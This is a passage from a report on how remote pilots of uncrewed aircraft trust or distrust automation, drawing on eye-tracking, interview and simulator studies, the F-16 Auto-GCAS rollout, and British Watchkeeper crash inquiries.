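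Text-based displays add to the difficulty. Glaholt (2014) explains in *Eye tracking in the cockpit* that people see fine detail only in the central few degrees of their vision. A pilot therefore has to look almost directly at a number to read it, but can hear a sound while looking elsewhere. One pilot told Hobbs's team that a control station showed pitch and roll only as digits, which made trends hard to follow, so the crew sometimes wrote the numbers down.

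Numbers are sometimes a better choice, however. In *Eye movement analysis of predator remotely piloted vehicle flight instrument display arrangement*, Xie tracked pilots' eyes as they used a simulated display and found the numeric heading easier to interpret than some instruments with moving text boxes. Pilots may be able to read a single value easily from a number but have trouble noticing how fast it is changing.

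### Where pilots look when they can't hear the engine

Grindley and colleagues report that, in an eye-tracking study Tvaryanas published in 2004, pilots scanned the engine instruments less when they had only visual cues. Remote pilots might be expected to check these instruments more often than crewed pilots do, since they can't hear the engine. But a change in the engine's sound may prompt a pilot in a cockpit to look at the gauge, while a remote pilot has to remember to look without that prompt.

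Tvaryanas used a Predator simulator and a head-mounted eye tracker. Glaholt lists task difficulty and mental workload as the factors in the study and does not mention sound. Tvaryanas may therefore not have compared flights with and without engine noise, and the missing cues may be an untested explanation for the reduced scan.

Williams tested sound in the experiment that compared pilots with non-pilots. Half of the participants heard simulated engine noise throughout the flight and an alarm when something failed. The others had to notice that a number on the screen had turned red. A quarter of those without sound failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, while everyone with sound responded in time. Because the same people heard both the engine noise and the alarm, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

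Sound did not improve responses when the heading control failed. The aircraft drifted off its set heading, and the warning appeared only once it was ten degrees off. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the recovery button before the warning, but none of the pilots with sound or the non-pilots did. Some participants had clearly noticed the drift, because they moved the cursor over the button and waited.

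Three people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that pilots who expect an alarm may wait for it, while those without one act on how they read the trend. Acting early was correct in this experiment, but on a real flight the same pilot might step in just before the automation corrected the drift.

More than a decade later, Grindley and colleagues found no published research on whether sounds from an aircraft's systems help remote pilots detect errors and solve problems. Williams's experiment comes close to testing this, but its participants responded by pressing a recovery button, which takes little diagnosis.

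### When a correct response looks like a failure

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect, and they have to work out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. One common cause is mode confusion, in which the pilot thinks the automation is following one set of rules when it is following another.

Suppose a pilot tells an uncrewed aircraft to descend from 12,000 feet to 10,000, and it gathers speed on the way down. Flying above its speed limit could damage the aircraft, so it has a protective mode that interrupts the descent if it reaches that limit. The timings in this example are invented.

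| Time | What the aircraft does | What the display shows | What the pilot concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Begins to descend | A target height of 10,000 feet | The descent has started |
| 40 seconds | Reaches its speed limit at 11,000 feet and raises its nose to slow down | The same target height, and a new three-letter mode label in one corner | The descent is continuing |
| 50 seconds | Climbs slightly as it slows | A height of 11,100 feet and rising | The height control has failed |
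| 55 seconds | Lowers its nose on the pilot's command | A falling height and a speed above the limit | Taking control has worked |

Every figure on the display was correct throughout. The pilot made a mistake because the most prominent one, the target height, no longer reflected the aircraft's immediate goal. If the pilot had not intervened, the aircraft would have slowed and then resumed its descent.

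The pilot's conclusion was still reasonable. A failed height control could have caused the same climb, and the pilot could have told the difference only by checking the speed or noticing the small label. The pilot would have thought a failure much less likely after seeing a plain message that the aircraft had interrupted the descent to slow down.

Real control stations have the weaknesses that make this sequence possible. Hobbs's list of design faults includes unintuitive automation and displays that do not clearly show its mode. Some stations also use the same alarm tone for several problems, and pilots may stop paying attention to an alarm that sounds too often.

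Grindley's interviewees often noticed a change in the aircraft when it did something they did not expect, such as descending when it should have been level. One pilot said automatic speed and height holds could do the opposite of what the pilot had asked, and then "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing".

Cameron Devries of Textron Systems Australia told Marchbank that some uncrewed aircraft can respond to an engine failure by cutting their electrical load and turning for home. An error signal on the display warns the operator that these automatic steps are coming, but it helps only operators who have learned what the steps are.

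### What remote pilots linked with trust and distrust

Grindley and colleagues marked passages in their interview transcripts where a pilot linked a factor to higher or lower trust, then counted these references for each factor.

| Factor | References linked with distrust | References linked with trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too little knowledge of the system | 17 | – |
| Aircraft status | 16 | 11 |
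| Technological conditions | 14 | – |
| Display indications | 10 | 6 |
| Absent information | 9 | – |
| Interaction with the system | 7 | – |
| Direct past experience | – | 14 |
| Factual knowledge of the system | – | 6 |

A dash means the published list has no entry. The list leaves out rarely mentioned factors. "Aircraft status" covers what the aircraft is doing and which mode it is in. "Technological conditions" covers how the equipment produces and presents information.

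Aircraft status comes second in both columns. Pilots tended to trust an aircraft when they could tell what state it was in, especially if it was still flying, and to distrust it when they could not. One pilot would not have trusted the aircraft during a fault "because I don't know what it's doing". That distrust might have disappeared if the display had explained the manoeuvre.

The largest count was for too little knowledge of the system, which a better display might not solve. In the worked example, a message reading "speed protection active" would mean little to a pilot who had never heard of speed protection. Knowledge may not be enough either, since a pilot who understands every mode still has to find out which one is active.

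These counts don't measure how strongly each factor affects trust. A talkative pilot can add several references to one factor, and a single remark can count towards more than one factor. The interviews were also about interventions, so problems naturally came up. Differences as small as those between 17, 16 and 14 references mean very little.

Pilots may mention some subjects most often because they deal with them most often. Display indications were the most common topic across the interviews, with 215 references, but only 16 of the references counted here link them with trust or distrust. Remote pilots work from screens, so they could hardly describe a fault without mentioning what the displays showed.

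Some factors may result from distrust rather than cause it. For example, references to "interaction with the system" often described pilots taking control because they were already unsure what the aircraft would do next.

### Doubting the aircraft and doubting the data

A pilot who sees an alarming reading may doubt the aircraft or the reading itself. One of Grindley's interviewees described doubting the readings during a fault: "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?" A pilot in that position might have great confidence in the autopilot and still not know whether the aircraft was in the air.

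Doubt about the aircraft and doubt about its data have different remedies. If the aircraft is unreliable, engineers need to fix it, and if it is better than the pilot thinks, the pilot needs to learn what it can do. Neither remedy helps a pilot who can't tell whether a height reading is one second or one minute old. That pilot needs to know the age of the data or have a second source to check it against.

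They also have different effects on the choice to take control. When the ground software freezes, the autopilot still has good data, so the aircraft's chance of recovering by itself (a) stays the same. But its chance under the pilot's control (h) falls, because the pilot would be flying on old information. This strengthens the case for leaving the aircraft alone, even though a pilot who has lost a clear picture of it may badly want to take control.

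A blocked sensor on the aircraft can also lower a pilot's trust in the automation. One interviewee suspected the automation was getting bad information and did not trust it to do the right thing, so the pilot had it fly faster. The extra speed gave a safety margin in case the airspeed reading was wrong, and the pilot left the rest of the flying to the automation. A pilot who had simply decided the aircraft was untrustworthy might have taken over completely.

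To respond well, the pilot has to work out where the fault is. If every reading stops changing at once, the cause is more likely to be the link or the ground software. If only the airspeed looks wrong and doesn't fit the engine power and nose angle, the cause is more likely to be the sensor. A pilot may not have time to compare the readings when the aircraft is near the ground, and some control stations make this harder by spreading them over several screens.

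Missing cues can also make pilots rely on automation more, whether or not they trust it. Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer who is also chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, told Marchbank that a remote pilot can't hear the rush of wind that signals a dive. He said automation has to make up for this, which increases reliance on it.

The difference between the two doubts also affects how to interpret Grindley's survey, in which operators with more crewed experience gave lower ratings. An uncrewed aircraft system includes the radio link and the control station as well as the aircraft. Operators who had flown with an engine they could hear may have given the station a low rating, even if they thought the aircraft flew itself well.

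## How trust changes after a fault

If pilots from crewed aircraft distrust automation because of what they have seen it do, their trust should rise as they watch it work and fall when it fails. If their distrust is a fixed habit, new evidence should barely change it. No study seems to have followed such pilots through their first years at a control station. The closest evidence comes from experiments with faulty automation and from interviews with F-16 pilots about a system that can take control from them.

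### Expectations before first use

People often start by assuming automation is perfect. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, this leads them to trust a machine too much at first and then lose trust quickly after any error. They also react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off.

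Test pilots seem to start with the opposite assumption. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports on 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which briefly takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. Eleven of the pilots marked their first and latest levels of trust on a graph much like Lee and See's. They tended to start below the diagonal, trusting the system too little, and to finish just below it. The pilots described a healthy scepticism as part of their training.

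The pilots drew these points from memory, plotting their trust against their own opinion of the system's capability. The graph therefore shows that they came to trust the system about as much as they thought it deserved, but not whether that opinion was correct.

Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind Auto-GCAS, and pilots said this gave them more trust in the system before they flew it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. But rumours could do harm. One blamed Auto-GCAS for failing on an aircraft that did not have it, and some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. Pilots who move to uncrewed aircraft could likewise arrive with opinions based on stories about a different model.

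### Trust during uneventful flights

Trust can grow slowly when nothing goes wrong, although pilots may still want to take over at certain moments. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* describes a test programme that recorded about 200 hours of taxiing and flying between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed recordings and rated how much they had trusted the automation, from 0 to 1. They also estimated the threshold of trust they needed to leave it in control. In the study's model, a person steps in when this threshold rises above their trust.

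The threshold was very low during taxiing, rose during the take-off run and was highest at landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the autopilot disconnect switch. During the cruise, trust gradually increased as the automation followed its path more precisely than the pilot did and gave a smoother ride.

One pilot sometimes took over during taxiing out of impatience, not distrust, because the automation accelerated and braked so gently. To measure the aircraft's stability, the team also had to rock it back and forth at different speeds. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, even though they knew the automation had finer control. This preference looks more like a reluctance to give up control.

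A rising threshold near the ground makes more sense for a pilot on board with a hand on the controls than for a remote pilot using a satellite link, who has the least chance of correcting a mistake at that point. A pilot who learned to be most ready to take over during landing might therefore keep a habit that works badly from a control station.

These flights provide little evidence about faults, because the study covered normal operations. The participants also rated their trust well after the event, based partly on how often the pilot had disconnected the autopilot, so the ratings can't show that low trust caused the disconnections. Most of the study's authors worked for the company developing the automation.

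### After automated tasks fail

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (*Drones*, 2025) tested what happens when automation fails repeatedly. Twenty students at Beijing Jiaotong University took part, and the analysis included 19 of them. They used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while automation handled warning lights and gauges, radio settings, and fuel pumps.

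Each student completed ten six-minute trials, one without failures. In the other nine, the automation failed on one, two or three of its tasks, for one, two or three one-minute periods. The students had to do the failed tasks themselves while still tracking the target. After each trial, they filled in questionnaires about their trust and workload.

Trust was significantly lower after one period of failure than after none, but further periods made no significant difference. When the researchers compared trust by the number of failed tasks, it fell significantly with the second failed task and changed little with the third. Trust may have reached a floor, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed smaller declines.

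Students' tracking was significantly worse with two periods of failure than with one, even though their trust hardly changed. Their trust ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the extra failures disrupted their work.

The researchers also used a statistical analysis to argue that failures increased workload by lowering trust. However, the students rated both at the end of each trial, so the extra work could just as easily have made them trust the automation less.

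The students had to take over when the automation stopped, so the results don't show whether they would have chosen to switch it off or leave it running. The study also collected only one trust rating per trial, too few to show how quickly trust returned. It cites earlier work by Lee in which trust dropped after failures and recovered once the automation ran without faults. The students were beginners with less than an hour of practice, and they saw far more failures in an hour than a remote pilot would normally see.

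### Trust ratings and actual use

Experienced pilots do not necessarily use automation less when it becomes less reliable. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that the 17 Army aviators described earlier, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, used automation at about the same rate at both levels of reliability. The aviators performed four simulated tasks similar to the students', but could switch on automation for any of the four.

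Neither aviators' general trust in automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. The type of task mattered more. They chose to automate fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but radio communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch automation on when they reported a heavier workload.

The aviators scored better when they used automation more, but they did not report a lighter workload. They may have put the effort they saved on the tasks into watching the automation. Total flight hours did not predict their scores.

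The aviators used 70 per cent reliable automation as often as a 90 per cent reliable version, which could have been sensible even though it looks like poor calibration. Someone handling four tasks may do better with imperfect help than with none. Each trial also lasted only about five minutes, so the aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both versions seemed good enough.

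In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues recruited 22 soldiers who operated the Army's Gray Eagle or Shadow uncrewed aircraft. During a one-hour simulated mission, an automated aid reported where it had detected armoured vehicles, and the operators had to check whether the vehicles were there. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half.

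The researchers expected the difference in accuracy to change trust by about one standard deviation, a large effect. They found an effect of less than 0.2 standard deviations, and neither of the two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups. Covid-19 restrictions stopped them from recruiting the 34 people they wanted. With 11 people in each group, the study had about a four in ten chance of missing a true effect of one standard deviation. The design may also have weakened the effect, because operators had to check every detection whether or not they trusted the aid.

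On two individual questions, operators with the more accurate aid did rate it as more consistent and say they were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain. The gap in trust also seemed largest among the most tired operators, most of whom had started the experiment after working more than 12 hours that day. Tired people might pay more attention to whether an aid saves them work. But the researchers divided 22 people into six groups by fatigue and accuracy, so one or two unusual answers could have produced this pattern.

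Wilson and colleagues recorded how operators used the aid but published results only from the questionnaires, so the experiment gives no evidence about reliance. The operators also did not have to decide whether to take control, because someone else was managing the aircraft.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Missed conflicts and false alarms can lower trust equally but have opposite effects on what people do. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to monitor simulated drones with help from a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss real conflicts or to give false alarms. They measured trust, compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance, here in the narrower sense of not intervening while the aid is silent.

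Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid missed conflicts or gave false alarms. But people complied more with the aid that missed conflicts, and relied more on silence from the aid that gave false alarms. Earlier researchers had wondered whether such differences arose because people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Behaviour still differed when Jackson's team made the two equally noticeable.

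This behaviour can be sensible, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose drones meet 100 times, 20 of the meetings are real conflicts, and each aid makes eight errors.

| | Aid that misses conflicts | Aid that gives false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real conflicts detected | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Chance of a conflict when the alarm sounds | 100% | 71% |
| Chance of a conflict when the aid is silent | 9% | 0% |

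Both aids are right 92 times out of 100, so a person might reasonably give them the same trust score. That single score would not show that the person should always believe an alarm from the first aid and never worry about silence from the second.

The system's failure to warn of faults could be a particular cause of over-intervention by remote pilots. Some of Grindley's interviewees had stepped in over faults that the system had not reported. After that, a pilot has good reason not to treat the absence of warnings as proof that all is well, and may step in on weaker evidence next time.

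### One faulty drone among four

A fault can also lower trust in equipment that had nothing to do with it. Psychologists call this the contagion or pull-down effect. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, cite a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice in which errors by an unreliable aid made people trust reliable aids less. If pilots react this way, one bad automatic landing could make them trust the aircraft's other systems less.

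A team led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, they picked one drone to attack a ground target and rated their trust in each drone.

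The pilots distinguished the faulty drone from the others. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that the error did not significantly reduce their trust in the three reliable drones. The unreliable drone also required more mental effort. In some missions, the researchers gave the drones two names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this made no clear difference to trust.

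These pilots had flown fighters such as the F-16 and F-35, so the result is modest evidence against the idea that cockpit experience makes people distrust all automation after one error. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small contagion effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

The error was also easy to isolate. Pilots could see, or were told, which drone had fallen behind, and it recovered without causing damage. On a single uncrewed aircraft, one failed sensor may feed the autopilot, the landing system and the pilot's display, so it would be reasonable to doubt all three. The pilot would be wrong only to doubt parts of the aircraft that the sensor couldn't affect.

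### How F-16 pilots came to accept automatic rescues

Auto-GCAS requires more trust from pilots than most automation does because it takes control without their permission, although they can switch it off. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from high acceleration. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up hard and then returns control.

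Many pilots at first opposed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the Air Force began introducing it to its F-16 fleet in September 2014 after considerable resistance. Its engineers had earlier tested it on a NASA drone. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators, uses the long delay in introducing the system as an example of distrust leading to deaths.

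The same presentation makes a similar argument about a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in fog at night in 2015, killing 11 people. The crew became disoriented soon after take-off and prepared an automatic hover, but engaged it far too late. They may have been reluctant to use automation, or they may not have realised how much trouble they were in.

The designers of Auto-GCAS tried to overcome resistance by ranking their aims. The system first had to do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). A system that could prevent more crashes but often interrupted missions might have saved fewer people, because pilots would have switched it off.

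Test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, so that engineers could learn when a takeover would feel unnecessary. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. As a result, Auto-GCAS waits until about 1.5 seconds before the last moment a pull-up could still clear the ground. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels roughly 350 metres in that time. Pilots told Koltai's team that the system did not act earlier than they would have.

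Unwanted activations matter so much because real rescues are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot makes 2,000 low passes in a career and the system takes over needlessly on one in 500, or four times in total. Most pilots never come within seconds of a crash, so those four mistakes could be all they ever see the system do. They might conclude that it is useless, even if it would save them in a real emergency.

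The 15 test pilots Lyons's team interviewed said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability and the way it recovered the aircraft, which matched their own training. The designers had aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

Most F-16 pilots had to learn about successful rescues from others. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes the first credited rescue, of an F-16 over Syria. In May 2016, a trainee from an allied country passed out during a manoeuvre over the United States, and Auto-GCAS recovered the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the system had saved four pilots by that August. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the trainee later met members of the squadron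 that had tested the system.

A rescue like the trainee's is unusually convincing because an unconscious pilot can't save the aircraft. In the expected-value rule, h is close to zero, and it is clear what would have happened without the automation. A remote pilot who watches an uncrewed aircraft recover from a fault, by contrast, may think that taking over would have worked just as well. Pilots also need to know how often a system interferes or fails, which a count of rescues doesn't show.

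In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, after the system had entered service. Pilots generally accepted Auto-GCAS and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance and the lives it had saved influenced their trust. When it had faults, they tended to blame the hardware, which may have preserved their trust in its decisions. Pilots also said that activations did not harm reputations, which surprised the researchers. Reputational harm could have been a serious obstacle because some decision-makers had believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system.

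In *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, Richardson, Truong and Choi (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered Auto-GCAS useful tended to use it more. How easy it was to use was only moderately linked to how useful pilots thought it was. It is unclear from the survey whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to find it useful by using it.

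More trust was not always better. Three of Koltai's 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. The display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as the system gets closer to taking control. They help pilots anticipate the system, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can fly. Ho and colleagues likewise found that this cue might change how pilots flew on operations.

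### Fixed reluctance or learning from evidence

In the F-16 studies, test pilots began with too little trust in the system and gained more as they saw it work. This fits learning better than a fixed reluctance to give up control. Most said they would be comfortable with automation that did a whole job and told them about it afterwards, even though their training had taught them to be independent and make life-or-death decisions themselves.

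But these test pilots had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made them unusually positive. Ho's operational pilots are better evidence in that respect, though they too were interviewed rather than studied in a controlled experiment. Auto-GCAS also controls the aircraft only briefly, and acts when the pilot is probably unable to. Pilots can accept that more easily than they can watch an uncrewed aircraft handle a long emergency they feel able to manage themselves.

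Some pilots also remained reluctant despite good evidence that the automation worked. Several fighter pilots told Koltai's team that Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but they did not need it themselves. They seem to have accepted that it worked while overestimating their own ability to avoid a crash. More demonstrations of the system would not necessarily correct that mistake.

Operators without a cockpit background can also be reluctant to use automation. Wilson and colleagues give an example of disuse among Army operators, who are not required to have flown crewed aircraft. Some reject the Shadow's highly reliable automatic landing and land it manually, which requires a complicated checklist and creates more chances for error. Wilson and colleagues do not say how often this happens or why, but the example suggests that people can learn to prefer manual control at a control station.

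Age may also matter. Test pilots often told Koltai's team that younger pilots, who had grown up with more automation, accepted it more readily. The team did not test this, but if it is true, some of the reluctance attributed to cockpit experience could be due to when pilots trained.

Remote pilots may also have fewer chances to learn whether they can trust the automation, especially if they always take over from it. F-16 pilots could hear about a colleague who survived because of Auto-GCAS. When an uncrewed aircraft recovers by itself, there is nobody on board to save, and pilots outside the crew may never hear about the recovery.

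## What happened when crews stepped in

Accident investigators can compare what a remote crew did with the aircraft's record of what its automation was doing. Sometimes they can also work out what would have happened if the crew had acted differently. The comparison is fairly clear in several British military cases, in which one pilot cut an engine, two crews switched off a protection, and one operator flew the aircraft by hand.

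### WK050: an engine cut at 40 feet

Watchkeeper lands by itself and has no wheel brakes, so a hook catches a cable laid across the runway to stop it. Its main wheels have no switch to detect the ground, so the onboard computer uses height, acceleration and rotation to work out whether the aircraft has landed. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), Thales, the manufacturer, told investigators that a switch would probably break on the rough landing strips the military wanted to use.

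On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, and veered to the right. According to the official report, quoted in the BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, the computer did not register the landing, so it began an automatic go-around as the aircraft neared the end of the runway. The aircraft had climbed to 40 feet (12 metres) when the pilot cut the engine. It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

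According to the report, the engine cut caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around, and the crew could then have commanded another approach. This is more certain than in most accidents because the programmed manoeuvre was already under way and the engine was working. The aircraft had an excellent chance of surviving if left alone and almost none without power at 40 feet, so by the expected-value test, cutting the engine was very probably an over-intervention.

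The pilot may still have had an understandable reason for cutting the engine. From the control station, the aircraft appeared to have landed long, drifted off line and then accelerated towards the end of the runway. Cutting the engine would have been a sensible way to stop it if it had still been on the ground. The pilot may have been confused about which mode the aircraft was in, or reacted to the veer a few seconds too late. The pilot might also have thought the aircraft was out of control and wanted to bring it down before it reached anyone. A school less than a mile from the crash site was holding a sports day.

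It is unclear whether the pilot had ever flown a crewed aircraft. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a user-submitted entry on the Aviation Safety Network, lists 47 Regiment Royal Artillery as the operator. This doesn't establish who was at the controls, since soldiers and contractors had flown Watchkeeper together from the same airfield a year earlier. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed some personal information from the report when releasing it after a freedom of information request. The accident is good evidence that a remote pilot can intervene too much, but not that cockpit experience makes this more likely.

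### WK031: a landing registered in mid-air

WK050's computer did not register that the aircraft had landed. On two earlier flights, crews switched off the system that would normally have abandoned the approach, and the Watchkeeper computers then registered a landing while the aircraft were still in the air.

During an approach, the computer checks for about 20 problems, such as a wrong speed, an incorrect path or conflicting height readings. If it finds one, it abandons the landing and sends the aircraft to a go-around point. Crews can override some of these aborts individually, as the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains. They can also select "master override", which suppresses every abort except one they command themselves. Thales recommended master override for situations in which another go-around might put people at greater risk.

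Forecasts of thunderstorms cut short WK031's training flight from West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. The aircraft had two laser altimeters to measure its height just above the runway. According to FlightGlobal, the crew expected the wet surface to upset the readings and cause an abort. They overrode the check that compares the two altimeters, then selected master override.

The override also affected when the computer began checking for touchdown. It normally does so only within a metre of the runway. If the altimeters disagree and the crew have overridden the resulting abort, the computer stops using the altimeters and starts checking at a height of 20 metres, to allow for errors in its satellite-based height. WK031 was 10 to 15 feet up in turbulent air when its computer wrongly registered a touchdown. The computer then pushed the nose down, as it would after a real landing, and the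 aircraft dived into the ground.

The control station indicated that WK031 had landed. The crew learned of the crash from a call on the airport's radio frequency and tried to cut the engine, but the command had no effect because the link was gone.

Without the overrides, the computer might well have abandoned the approach, and the crew would have had to try again with thunderstorms on the way. This makes their decision harder to judge than the engine cut on WK050. They gave up a protection to avoid a real danger, and it is uncertain how many more attempts the weather would have allowed.

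The crew in this case may also have had the most relevant background. According to a press account carried by UAS Vision, a drone news site, the civilian contractors flying WK031 included "two experienced former RAF pilots". FlightGlobal's summary of the inquiry confirms that the operators were civilians but doesn't mention the RAF, so the RAF detail rests on that one account. Even if it is right, it doesn't establish which crew member wanted the override, or whether a crew without cockpit experience would have chosen differently.

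The government published its *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* in August 2016. By then, an Army crew had lost another Watchkeeper in much the same way.

### WK006: an abort that worked until the crew overrode it

On 2 November 2015, WK006 returned to Boscombe Down, in Wiltshire, after more than four hours in the air. Cloud was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The ground equipment that normally guides a landing was out of action, so the aircraft relied on satellite navigation and its own motion sensors.

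The crew knew that cloud could reflect the altimeters' laser beams and make the aircraft seem too close to the ground. Before the first approach, they followed an approved procedure to override the abort that this would cause. They tried to land three times.

| Approach | Aborts the crew had overridden | What the computer registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | False warnings about closeness to the ground | A height below one metre, but no landing | Automatic abort |
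| Second | The same | A height below one metre, then a touchdown and a bounce | Automatic abort |
| Third | All automatic aborts | The same touchdown and bounce, then a completed landing | Dive from 23 feet |

After the first abort, the crew sent the landing command again in case the aircraft had not received it. WK006 turned towards the start of its approach route instead of resuming the landing, so the crew commanded an abort themselves.

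The false landing on the third approach began at about 360 feet. The lasers reflected off the cloud and gave a height of less than a metre, so the computer began checking for a touchdown. The aircraft was also above its planned path and pitched down sharply to reach it. The pitch-down happened to meet the software's test for wheels hitting a runway.

The computer had also registered a false touchdown on the second approach. When the aircraft did not complete its landing within a few seconds, the computer abandoned the approach, which also cleared the false touchdown from its memory. On the third approach, master override blocked this automatic abort. A further change in acceleration then met the computer's test for being firmly on the ground, although WK006 was still more than 300 feet up.

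WK006 continued down a normal path for most of a minute. At 23 feet, when the aircraft should have begun to level off, its computer started the steps that follow a landing. The computer deflected the tail surfaces to press the nosewheel onto the runway, and the aircraft hit the ground in a 35-degree dive.

The second and third approaches were close to a paired trial. Both had the same aircraft, crew, fog and false touchdown, but the crew had blocked the abort only on the third. On the second, the aircraft climbed away safely, and it would almost certainly have done the same on the third if the crew had left the protection on.

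Another go-around would not have guaranteed a safe landing. The fog might have persisted, and the captain knew that it would be dark in less than 90 minutes. Neither the crew nor the ground team was used to recovering the aircraft at night. But WK006 had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours, and the crew had about three hours of duty time left. The inquiry panel judged that the crew had selected master override too early, since they could have waited or asked for advice.

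The crew also had a last chance to prevent the crash about a minute before impact, when their screens showed a "land status timeout" caution. The same caution had appeared before each automatic abort. Pressing the abort key would have reset the computer to its airborne state. But the crew had selected master override to get past the automatic abort, and they did not understand the landing software well enough to know what the caution meant.

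The pilot had about 178 hours in crewed aircraft, enough for the more experienced group in Grindley's survey, but only 48 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper. The captain, who sat behind the two operators, had worked with uncrewed aircraft for ten years, and there is no crewed flying in the inquiry's account of his career. Before selecting the override, the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, a former soldier with 435 hours on Watchkeeper. Because several people discussed the decision, it would be hard to blame it on the pilot's cockpit training.

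### Why an override is not manual control

Master override leaves the automation flying the aircraft but stops it from aborting the landing, whereas manual control hands the flying to the pilot. The WK031 and WK006 crews could not adjust the nose angle or land by hand, so they depended more on the landing software after they intervened.

The crews seem to have trusted the aircraft to find the runway and land properly, but thought its safety checks might stop it for no good reason. A cautious crew with little faith in the landing software might have kept the checks on and waited for better weather.

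Here the expected-value test has to compare the aircraft's chances under automation with its protections and under automation without them. The pilot's skill at flying by hand is irrelevant, because the automation flies the aircraft either way. WK006 had a good chance of surviving the next few minutes with the protections and, as it turned out, none without them.

The crew had some reason to dismiss the aborts. They had learned from the approved cloud procedure that the aircraft could give false height warnings and that overriding these was normal. The inquiry found that this had led them to expect a safe landing on the first attempt. Crews who get used to overriding one false warning can easily mistake the next abort for another false warning.

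The crew were right that the alarm rested on bad data, because the altimeters were wrong and WK006 was well above the ground. But they should still have abandoned the approach instead of ignoring the alarm, because the computer was going to use the false reading to control the landing.

Too much trust may also have contributed. According to The Register, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales's documents for describing Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. He thought this had probably given operators expectations "beyond its true capabilities". Thales had also applied cloud limits to its own landings at West Wales Airport since 2013, but had not told the Army operators at Boscombe Down about them.

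The crews in these crashes blocked a protection that they should probably have left on, particularly on WK006, but they then relied on software with a serious flaw, in weather it could not handle. Describing the crashes simply as cases of crews who would not trust automation is therefore misleading.

### WK042: bad airspeed and no way to fly by hand

In other cases, the automation itself was flying the aircraft toward a crash. On 3 February 2017, operators from Thales and its joint venture UAV Tactical Systems were flying WK042 from West Wales Airport to test de-icing equipment. The aircraft stalled and fell into Cardigan Bay.

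The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the flight-control software had been using an inaccurate airspeed. The onboard computer had calculated this airspeed from faulty air-pressure readings. Janes reported that ice had affected the probes that take these readings. Watchkeeper carries two sets of probes so that one can back up the other, but the backup helps less when the same icy air reaches both.

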